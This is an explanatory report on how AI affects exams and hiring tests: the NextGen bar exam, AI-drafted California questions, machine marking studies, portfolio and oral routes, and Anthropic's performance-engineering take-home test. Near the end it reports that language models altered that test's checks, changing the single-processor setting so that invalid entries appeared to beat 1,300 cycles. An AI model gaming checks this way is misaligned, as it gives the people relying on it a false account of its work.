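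### Whether the new format is harder for a model

Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI model on NextGen questions. The nearest evidence comes from the old performance test. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2024) reports that GPT-4 passed it, with answers marked by the researchers' own team. Martínez, who recalculated GPT-4's percentile, told the New York State Bar Association that models struggle more on tasks closer to lawyers' daily work (NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*). If that were still true, a skills exam would be harder for a model than the old one.

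For current models the opposite seems more likely, because NextGen often supplies the law. In the Polish appeal-chamber exam, models extracted facts from documents almost perfectly but failed to choose the rule that governed the case. In the flooded-apartment set, the examiners give the relevant statute on screen. This helps a person who has forgotten the rule, but it also removes the step at which models did worst in the Polish exam.

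Models could probably answer the drafting questions too. In one sample, the candidate has to correct a court complaint that a law clerk drafted for a landscaping company. In the draft, the two sides agree to a second contract, for a fishpond, after the company has finished the first job. In the interview transcript, the owner says they agreed a few days after that job began. Finding the error means comparing two short texts, which models do quickly and well.

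The counselling questions also don't require candidates to talk to anyone. Candidates read that the tenant lives on a tight budget and takes the bus to work, facts a lawyer would normally learn by interviewing her. Medical exam questions leave out this part of the job too, and in the Oxford trial chatbots did much worse when members of the public had to describe the problem themselves.

Multiple choice still accounts for 49% of the score. According to NCBE's *About the Multiple-Choice Questions*, many of these questions will at first closely resemble those on the old exam, so that scores stay comparable. Descrybe found that leading models answered 88% to 94% of old-style questions correctly. The beta's average marks for each question type imply that candidates earned roughly 63% of the marks overall, and their average score of 617.5 falls within the range recommended for passing scores. A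 model that scored 90% on multiple choice would need just over a third of the marks on the written half to match that average. The comparison is rough because NCBE doesn't convert marks to scores in proportion, but a current model would very probably pass.

That doesn't make the exam invalid for people, for the same reasons as in Spain, but it means the new format depends on a secure room, just as the old one did.

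### AI-written questions in California

Examiners can also use AI to write exam questions. California replaced NCBE's multiple-choice questions with its own in February 2025, partly to save money. In April, the State Bar of California disclosed that its testing consultant, ACS Ventures, had used AI to help write 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions. The test-preparation company Kaplan had written 100, and the other 48 came from an exam for first-year law students.

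The State Bar said expert panels had reviewed the questions and the exam's reliability met its target. Law professors objected that non-lawyers had drafted questions with AI, and that the consultant responsible for those questions then helped judge whether the exam worked. The California Supreme Court, which oversees the State Bar, said it hadn't known about the AI questions and ordered the State Bar to return to NCBE's questions for July.

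Candidates and the court learned only after the exam that AI had written first drafts of questions, and a review is less convincing when the reviewer is checking its own work. These are bigger problems than the use of AI for drafting, since a sound review process can catch a bad question whoever drafted it.

*AI and the Bar Exam* (Scheer, 2025) sets out NCBE's policy as of summer 2025. NCBE had not used AI to write or mark any live question, and it promised to tell states at least a year before doing so. It had tested a first set of questions, written jointly by people and AI, on volunteers who knew the questions were experimental. Darin Scheer, an NCBE trustee, gives the example of a question with ten stages of development. AI might produce raw material in the first two or three, and the lawyers, professors and judges on the drafting committees would do the rest.

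NCBE decides what to test from its survey of new lawyers' work, which it launched in 2019, before lawyers had chatbots. To test responsible AI use on the same basis, it would have to study legal practice again. *To Restrict or Not to Restrict* (Academic Support, 2026), a post on a blog for law teachers, suggests a separate supervised exercise in which candidates find errors in an AI-written analysis, check its sources and explain whether it is fit for a client. The post argues that a good lawyer may use AI carelessly, and that somebody who knows little law can't tell when AI is wrong.

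### What machine marking could save

Skills exams cost more to mark than multiple choice. By NCBE's counts, the 1,500 people in the beta wrote about 32,400 answers. With two graders per answer, that makes about 64,800 marks, or 43 per candidate. If each mark took three minutes, marking would take more than two hours per candidate.

Models can mark exam answers for very little money, and on some school exams they do it well. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers to mock versions of the GCSE, the exam that most pupils in England take at 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer. The researchers gave each model the question, the mark scheme and the answer, and asked only for a mark. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical marks, and that penalises large disagreements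 more than small ones.

| Subject | The two examiners with each other | Best model with the examiners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 |

A model can agree with examiners better than they agree with each other, because when two examiners are compared, both make errors. Suppose that each examiner gives the deserved mark plus or minus a random error. A marker who always gave the deserved mark would differ from each examiner only by that examiner's error. If two examiners have an ordinary correlation of 0.65, this perfect marker would correlate with each of them at the square root of 0.65, or about 0.81. The best model's 0.75 in English is therefore very good but not perfect.

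Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120, and the cheaper models often did about as well as the expensive ones. But all three researchers work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's mock exams. The table also shows the best of several models in each subject, which slightly overstates how well AI performs, and English had only eight questions.

Other research gives reasons for caution. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.48 to 0.60 with the examiner for three open models that had no special training. They matched the examiner's mark exactly in about 30% of cases, though training on 1,483 of the examiner's marks brought models much closer. The three models were weaker than the ones Fox and colleagues used, so the two results don't conflict.

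*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) has more worrying findings for a bar exam. Every model, from three companies, placed too many answers near the middle of the scale, even when instructed not to. Suppose, for example, that the average mark is 6, the pass mark is 5, and a model moves every mark a third of the way towards the average. An answer that deserves 4.5 then gets 5 and passes.

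Sentence complexity also affected the models' marks but not the human marks. That could disadvantage candidates who write in a second language. Using several models didn't solve the problem, because the models agreed with one another most at the institution where they were least accurate.

The safest way to save on grading would be to replace one of the two human graders with a model and send large disagreements to a second person. That would remove nearly half of the human marking. Comparing scores with a model's might also have exposed the beta grader who misapplied the guide. This method would still miss mistakes that the person and the model both make, so examiners would need two people to mark a random sample and compare the results. NextGen already has a marking guide for each question, and such guides usually help models mark law exams.

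### Oregon's portfolio route

Some states are trying to license lawyers based on evidence of their work. In *Practice-Ready Licensing*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, the law professors Deborah Merritt, Andrea Curcio and Eileen Kaufman argue that US bar exams fail in their purpose of protecting the public from incompetent lawyers, and they argue for other routes to a license.

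Oregon's Supreme Court approved the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination in November 2023, and it opened in 2024. Law graduates do 675 hours of paid legal work, about 17 weeks full time, under an experienced lawyer. They collect at least eight pieces of legal writing, lead at least two client interviews or counselling sessions, and conduct two negotiations. The state's bar examiners grade the portfolio, so a supervisor's approval alone doesn't earn a licence.

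The supervised practice route tests candidates in situations that NextGen can only imitate on paper. A real client may forget the important fact or get upset, and the other side in a negotiation can refuse. Candidates also earn money during the months that others spend studying. Supporters think the route would be fairer too. In 2021, the first-time pass rate on bar exams was 24 percentage points higher for white graduates than for Black graduates. The gap may well persist on NextGen, since white candidates in the beta test got 65% of the marks on an average question and Black candidates got 54%.

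The main weakness of supervised practice since 2023 has been that examiners see only the finished documents, so it is hard to tell how much of the work is the candidate's own. Lawyers now draft with AI, and models already write law exam answers at the level of top students. A candidate can therefore produce eight good documents without being able to write any of them alone. A supervisor who works with the candidate every day can notice more, but may not be watching when the candidate drafts and may also use AI to review the draft.

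Whether this matters depends on what the portfolio is meant to prove. If the licence certifies that somebody can do a lawyer's work with a lawyer's tools, a good document the candidate wrote with AI and checked properly is fair evidence. But an unchecked document looks the same if the AI happened to be right. Banning AI from portfolio work would make the evidence more reliable, but few examiners could enforce the ban, and candidates would be practising a way of working their employers may have abandoned.

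Supervisors' judgement is another weak point. Some supervisors employ the candidate and want a licensed lawyer as soon as possible. In the Nevada data, supervisors, peers and judges agreed only modestly about the same lawyer, so a candidate's result could depend on who supervised them. Having separate examiners grade the documents helps, but nobody outside the office sees the interviews and negotiations.

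Critics also object that portfolios aren't comparable. One candidate may write eight simple letters about leases and another eight appeal briefs, yet both receive a general licence. A fixed exam tests everyone on eight subjects in nine hours, with questions of similar difficulty. Defenders can reply that few lawyers practise in all eight subjects, and that the rules of professional conduct already forbid lawyers to take on work they can't do competently. Graduates also need to find a willing employer, which is harder in small towns and for people without connections. Other states generally don't accept an Oregon portfolio in place of a bar exam.

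Nevada is combining the approaches. In May 2025 its Supreme Court approved a three-part licence (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*). A state commission's 2023 plan consisted of a multiple-choice exam on basic subjects, a one-day performance test and a period of supervised practice. With AI widely available, this combination is better than a portfolio alone, because exams in a secure room show what candidates can do without help and supervised work shows how they deal with clients.

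### Questioning candidates about their own work

An oral examination would also address doubts about who wrote the documents, without a full written exam. The examiners would choose one of the eight documents on the day and question the candidate about it. For a letter on behalf of the tenant in the flooded apartment, they could ask why it relies on the rule against waivers, and what the candidate would advise if the open shutters had caused the leak. A candidate who had merely passed on an AI's draft would struggle with the second question, because the answer isn't in the letter.

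A candidate who rehearses with AI until they can answer unexpected questions about eight documents has learned the material. Surgeons in the United States already take an oral exam for certification by their specialist board, and Poland's appeal chamber ends its selection process with an interview.

The examiner time needed would be significant but manageable. Half an hour with two examiners takes one hour of examiner time per candidate, or 2,640 hours for a group the size of NextGen's first. That would add nearly half to the marking time estimated above for the beta. Oregon's portfolio route has far fewer candidates.

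Fairness is a harder problem. NextGen graders don't know whose answer they are marking, but oral examiners see and hear the candidate, and a foreign accent or nerves may influence them. Examiners also learn little about a candidate's general ability from one conversation about one document. They could reduce both problems by using the conversation only to decide whether the candidate understands the work, and leaving graders who don't know the candidate's identity to judge its quality.

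They would also need a second hearing with different examiners before refusing anyone. Suppose 5% of honest candidates do badly enough in a hearing to look like cheats. Among 2,640 honest people, one hearing would wrongly fail 132. If a second hearing were independent of the first, about seven would fail both. People who are nervous in one hearing tend to be nervous in the next, so the true number would be higher. These candidates should have another option, such as writing a similar document under supervision.

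An oral exam shows whether a candidate understands a document and can defend it, which is much of what a client or a judge needs from the lawyer who signs it. It can't show whether the candidate could have written the document without AI.

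## A hiring test that allows AI

Examiners could allow AI and measure what people can do with the tools they will have at work. Anthropic has run a hiring test this way since early 2024. More than 1,000 engineers have completed it, and Anthropic has redesigned it twice because new Claude models had caught up with the applicants.

### Speeding up a slow program

The test selects performance engineers, who make AI software run faster on the chips it uses. Tristan Hume, a lead on the performance team, tells its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). Hume advertised on Twitter in November 2023, and more promising people replied than the staff could interview. Hume then spent two weeks designing a take-home test.

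Candidates had four hours to speed up a program for an imaginary chip, which Hume simulated in software. Their score was the number of clock cycles (a chip's basic units of time) that their version took to run, so lower was better.

The imaginary chip can apply one instruction to several numbers at once and carry out several instructions in the same cycle. A program that does 1,000 additions one at a time takes 1,000 cycles. If each instruction adds eight pairs of numbers, the program takes 125 cycles, and with two such instructions per cycle it takes 63. The real task is harder because some steps must wait for the results of others and candidates have to manage the chip's memory themselves.

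The program moves many numbers through a branching table. In the version Anthropic later published, 256 numbers go through 16 rounds each, or 4,096 steps in all, according to *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* by Paradigm, an investment firm that hosts a public leaderboard for the test. The unimproved code takes 147,734 cycles, according to Mintlify's documentation of the test, or about 36 per step. The best two-hour solutions by people finish more than two steps per cycle.

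Anthropic normally asks applicants not to use AI in take-home tests. Hume allowed it because engineers use AI on the job, and because models struggled to finish long problems by themselves, so candidates would still have to show their own skill. Hume also wanted the task to resemble the job, to give candidates many chances to score, and to be too long for even the strong ones to finish.

Hume reports that the test predicted job performance well. The top scorer in the first batch soon worked around a software bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees. But Hume gives no figures, and Anthropic can't know how the people it rejected would have done. Licensing exams have the same limitation, since candidates who fail can't go on to practise.

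### How Claude caught up with the applicants

Hume writes in the introduction that Claude Opus 4 outperformed most applicants, but the detailed account shows that an earlier model already had. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the test could still identify the strongest applicants. Hume then tried Opus 4 before its release, and it beat almost every result that people had achieved in four hours.

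Nobody could explore the whole problem in four hours, so Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the next version there. According to Anthropic's (2026) notes on the test, the new starting code took 18,532 cycles, which meant candidates no longer had to make the first eightfold improvement themselves. Hume added features to the chip and removed a part of the task that Opus 4 had solved. He also cut the time to two hours, because candidates had trouble finding four free hours and this was delaying hiring by weeks.

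The two-hour test worked for several months. Hume then watched a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 reach the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there because it concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory ruled out further gains. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way round the limit, and after two hours it had matched the best human result. The person who achieved that result had relied heavily on Claude 4.

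The hint makes that run look better than an unaided attempt would. But in a more rigorous automated set-up, Opus 4.5 also beat people within two hours and kept improving after that.

| Attempt | Clock cycles |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4, many hours, automated set-up | 2,164 |
| Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about equal to the best person in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Opus 4.5, two hours, automated set-up | 1,579 |
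| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours, automated set-up | 1,487 |
| Opus 4.8, three hours | 1,378 |
| Opus 4.5, many hours, improved automated set-up | 1,363 |
| Claude Fable 5, four hours | 999 |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Paradigm, which warns that each is from a single run and that others may not be able to reproduce it. The other figures come from Anthropic. In January 2026 Anthropic said that the best person without a time limit had done substantially better than 1,363 cycles, but it didn't say how much better, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 has beaten that person too.

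### Why the test stops ranking people

Suppose three candidates would score 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 on their own. They are allowed to use an AI tool, and each submits the better answer, their own or the tool's.

| Tool's own score | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool allowed | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

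A tool that scores 70 makes A and B look the same, but C still stands out. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tool that scores 95 makes all three candidates look the same, so the test can't help an employer choose among them.

The test can rank candidates again only if they add something to the tool's answer. Suppose the employer writes harder tasks on which the tool scores 30 by itself, and A, B and C reach 35, 50 and 75 by working with it, which restores the ranking. A year later, a new model scores 70 on the same tasks without help. A and B now do best by submitting its answer unchanged, and one more improvement will bring the tool level with C. Harder tasks therefore work only until a better model arrives.

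An Anthropic experiment on programming a robot dog had a similar result. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team, which had help from Opus 4.1. The dog still failed to fetch the ball, so people had something left to add.

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested asking candidates to do substantially better than Claude does alone. Hume objected that Claude works too fast: people spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, so they would always be catching up with what Claude had just done, and their best strategy might be to sit back and watch. Other colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume rejected that partly because a ban is hard to enforce and because people still contribute a great deal at Anthropic with AI available, so a test that allows AI should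 be able to detect their contribution.

Allowing AI also makes scores depend on which tool a candidate has and how they run it. In two hours, the same model reached 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session and 1,579 in Anthropic's automated set-up. On Paradigm's list, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 produced a solution that took 1,990 cycles after three hours, twice as many as Fable 5's after four. An employer might accept that choosing good tools is part of the skill. An exam board would have to give everyone the same model, or candidates who could afford better software would have an advantage.

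Hiring tests are selection exams, and a licensing exam that allowed AI would have a different problem. If the cut score is 60, candidate A fails without AI but passes with any tool that scores 60 or more. Everyone else with the tool also passes, including people who have never studied the subject, so the licence would certify little more than access to the tool.

### From realistic tasks to puzzles

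Hume first chose a harder problem from work at Anthropic, which was to rearrange a table of data on a chip without making parts of the memory compete with each other. Claude helped build the new test in less than a day. Opus 4.5 then found an approach Hume hadn't thought of, which was to rearrange the whole calculation and leave the data where it was. That wouldn't have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Opus 4.5 failed at first but solved the new version when Hume gave it longer to think.

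Hume concluded that the problem was a bad choice because engineers working on many kinds of chip have struggled with it, so Claude had plenty of examples in its training data. People needed a problem on which reasoning would count for more than experience.

Hume took the idea for the test from the puzzle games of the studio Zachtronics. In one of them, players write programs for tiny chips that hold about ten instructions each and can remember only one or two numbers, so normal programming habits don't help much. Hume wrote puzzles with a similarly restricted instruction set, which candidates try to solve in as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still outperform the model.

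Hume deliberately supplied no tools for seeing what a program is doing. Candidates can print intermediate results or have a model build a proper viewer in a few minutes, and deciding which is worth the time is part of the test. Candidates can therefore still gain from using AI well, but not by asking it to solve the puzzle for them.

The puzzles rank candidates better, but they are less realistic. The first test resembled the job and measured skills close to those the job requires. Few engineers will ever write a program for a chip with ten instructions, so the puzzles measure a different ability, something like reasoning about an unfamiliar system. Hume regrets the change but thinks that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

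Many people have done most realistic tasks before, and models have learned from their work. Anthropic's performance engineers still debug difficult problems, design systems, check that they work correctly and simplify Claude's code themselves. Hume finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time, or without knowledge that only colleagues share. A two-hour test therefore has to leave out much of what makes a good engineer valuable, whichever kind of task it uses.

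Early results for the puzzles are encouraging. Hume writes that scores match the quality of candidates' past work well, and that one of Anthropic's most capable engineers has outscored every candidate so far. The post again gives no figures. A match with past work is also weaker evidence than a match with later performance, which Anthropic could now measure for the people it hired.

### Whether the puzzles have lasted

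Nobody appears to have published a later model's results on the puzzles. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026), from late October, still describes them as problems that Opus 4.5 couldn't solve. But Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and the jump to 999 cycles on the old test shows how much they have improved.

A related experiment suggests that puzzles like these were still hard for Claude in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly on *Opus Magnum*, another Zachtronics game, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a GLM model all beat it, according to Backlist, a site that collects posts about AI. Players build machines that move atoms around, so the game isn't a close match for Hume's puzzles. The result still suggests a weakness in the hiring test, because Hume only mentions trying the puzzles on Claude, and candidates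 may use other companies' models.

Anthropic can quickly replace a test that no longer works, since one person wrote the first version in two weeks. A licensing body can't work at that speed. The NextGen bar exam, for example, needed four years of trials to show that its questions were reliable and fair. The two-hour version of Anthropic's test worked for several months, so a bar exam built on tasks that models couldn't do at the time might be out of date before anyone took it.

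### Employers and exam boards that allow AI

Other employers have started to allow AI in interviews, and *A proposal* (Seldo, 2026), a blog post on hiring junior engineers, lists several. The design company Canva replaced its computer science fundamentals interview with one in which candidates must use AI. Meta did the same with one of its two on-site coding interviews. Google is trying out AI-assisted interviews, as well as interviews that test whether candidates understand existing code. Seldo notes that none of them is yet advertising a solution.

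Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026. Rieseberg (2026) writes in *Hunger beats tenure* that they used to be a weak but useful predictor and no longer have a point now that Claude is better at the exercises. TechSpot reports that Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement and looks instead for small prototypes that show taste and clear thinking. The change applies to only one team.

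Judging prototypes and portfolios by eye may be worse than the interviews it replaces. Seldo cites 2022 research that put the predictive validity of unstructured interviews at .19 and of structured ones, in which everyone gets the same questions, at .42. Squaring these correlations shows that unstructured interviews explain about 4% of the differences in job performance and structured ones about 18%. Seldo therefore proposes a structured test that allows AI. Each candidate questions a model playing a customer and builds the product with a second model. The employer looks at who works out what the customer needs.

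The proposal lets a model do the part that models do well, and tests whether a person can question a customer to learn facts that nobody has written down. But nobody has yet shown that a model couldn't question the customer equally well, and Google's AMIE questioned actors playing patients as well as people did.

OpenAI ran an open contest in training AI models and let entrants use AI agents. *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the contest helped the company find talented people, but that agents caused new difficulties with reviewing entries, scoring them and deciding who deserved the credit. OpenAI's staff reproduced every record-breaking entry, which is feasible for a leaderboard but hardly for thousands of exam scripts.

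Most employers are instead trying to keep AI out of hiring tests. TechSpot cites an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, in which about 70% had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions for this reason.

Exam bodies have been more cautious than the technology companies. The US bar examiners, ACCA and Spain's health ministry keep AI out of the exam room. In Pozniak (2026), *What's a good exam in the AI era?*, Alex Scharaschkin, head of assessment research at the English exam board AQA, says that exams should probably also test whether students can use AI tools intelligently and appropriately. Scharaschkin expects formal exams to keep a large traditional part after England changes its curriculum and assessment in 2028, and is interested in simulations and spoken exams. AQA has not reported any results for these suggestions.

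Rose Luckin, an emeritus professor at University College London, argues for going further. She tells Pozniak that exams without AI certify that people can work without the tools they will use every day, but "nothing about whether they can use those tools well".

### Whether checking AI requires unaided knowledge

The main argument for testing people without AI is that professionals have to check what it produces. Scharaschkin argues that the less students know, the less they can safely hand over to AI, because they can't tell whether its answer is reasonable. In an example quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Armin Ronacher asked a model for a rate limiter, which stops users from sending a service too many requests. The code ran, but it lacked the small random delays that keep blocked users from all trying again at the same moment. Ronacher says this is easy to fix for someone who knows rate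 limiters, but dangerous otherwise.

Anthropic's published test produced another example. On the first day, every entry that claimed fewer than 1,300 cycles was invalid, because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. In the typical case Anthropic describes, the simulator supports several processors, so a model adds code to use them. When that brings no improvement, the model "fixes" the setting that limits the chip to one processor. The people who sent in these entries either hadn't checked them or hadn't known what to look for.

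The evidence against also comes mainly from Anthropic. Rieseberg sees fairly new engineers overtake colleagues who are probably better programmers, and argues that accumulated knowledge of programming tools now matters less. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that hiring managers there increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo describes using a chatbot to attempt the task without understanding it at all.

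But the new engineers Rieseberg admires had already got through Anthropic's hiring process, so they knew a fair amount. Seldo points out that the junior share of Anthropic's engineering hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since 2025, which doesn't suggest that experience has lost its value. Wilmers and colleagues report that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents write. Nobody can check it all, and choosing what to check requires some idea of where mistakes are likely.

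How much someone needs to know to check an answer depends on the work. In Anthropic's test, a program counts the cycles and confirms that the result is right, so even someone who understands nothing about chips can verify an answer. They only have to make sure that nobody has altered the tests, and Anthropic now gives a one-line command for that. No such program exists for a legal opinion or a diagnosis, so the reader has to know enough to see that a cited article doesn't exist or that a symptom doesn't fit. In the medical trials, a model helped students much more than it helped members of the public, which is consistent with this, though the trials' tasks differed.

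Knowing the subject helps a person check a model's answers, but the benefit is hard to measure with an exam. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right. A checker who knows the subject corrects four of the five mistakes and wrongly changes one good answer, scoring 98. A checker who knows little corrects one mistake and spoils six good answers, scoring 90. The gap is only eight marks, and the weaker checker could narrow it to three by leaving the model's answers alone.

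Examiners could widen the gap by supplying answers that contain more mistakes than a good model would make. Suppose that 40 of the 100 answers are wrong and that both checkers are as accurate as before. The checker who knows the subject corrects 32 of them, changes about one right answer to a wrong one, and ends with 91 right. The other corrects eight, spoils about four, and ends with 64. The law teachers' blog suggested a supervised exercise that would work like this, in which candidates look for errors in an AI-written analysis.

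Candidates in such an exam would judge a machine's work without a machine's help. The task would be closer to real work than Hume's puzzles are, and it would still work when a better model came out, as long as the room was secure. It would still be unrealistic in one respect, because candidates who know that the paper is full of mistakes will look for them, while a lawyer or a doctor whose software is right 95% of the time may stop looking.
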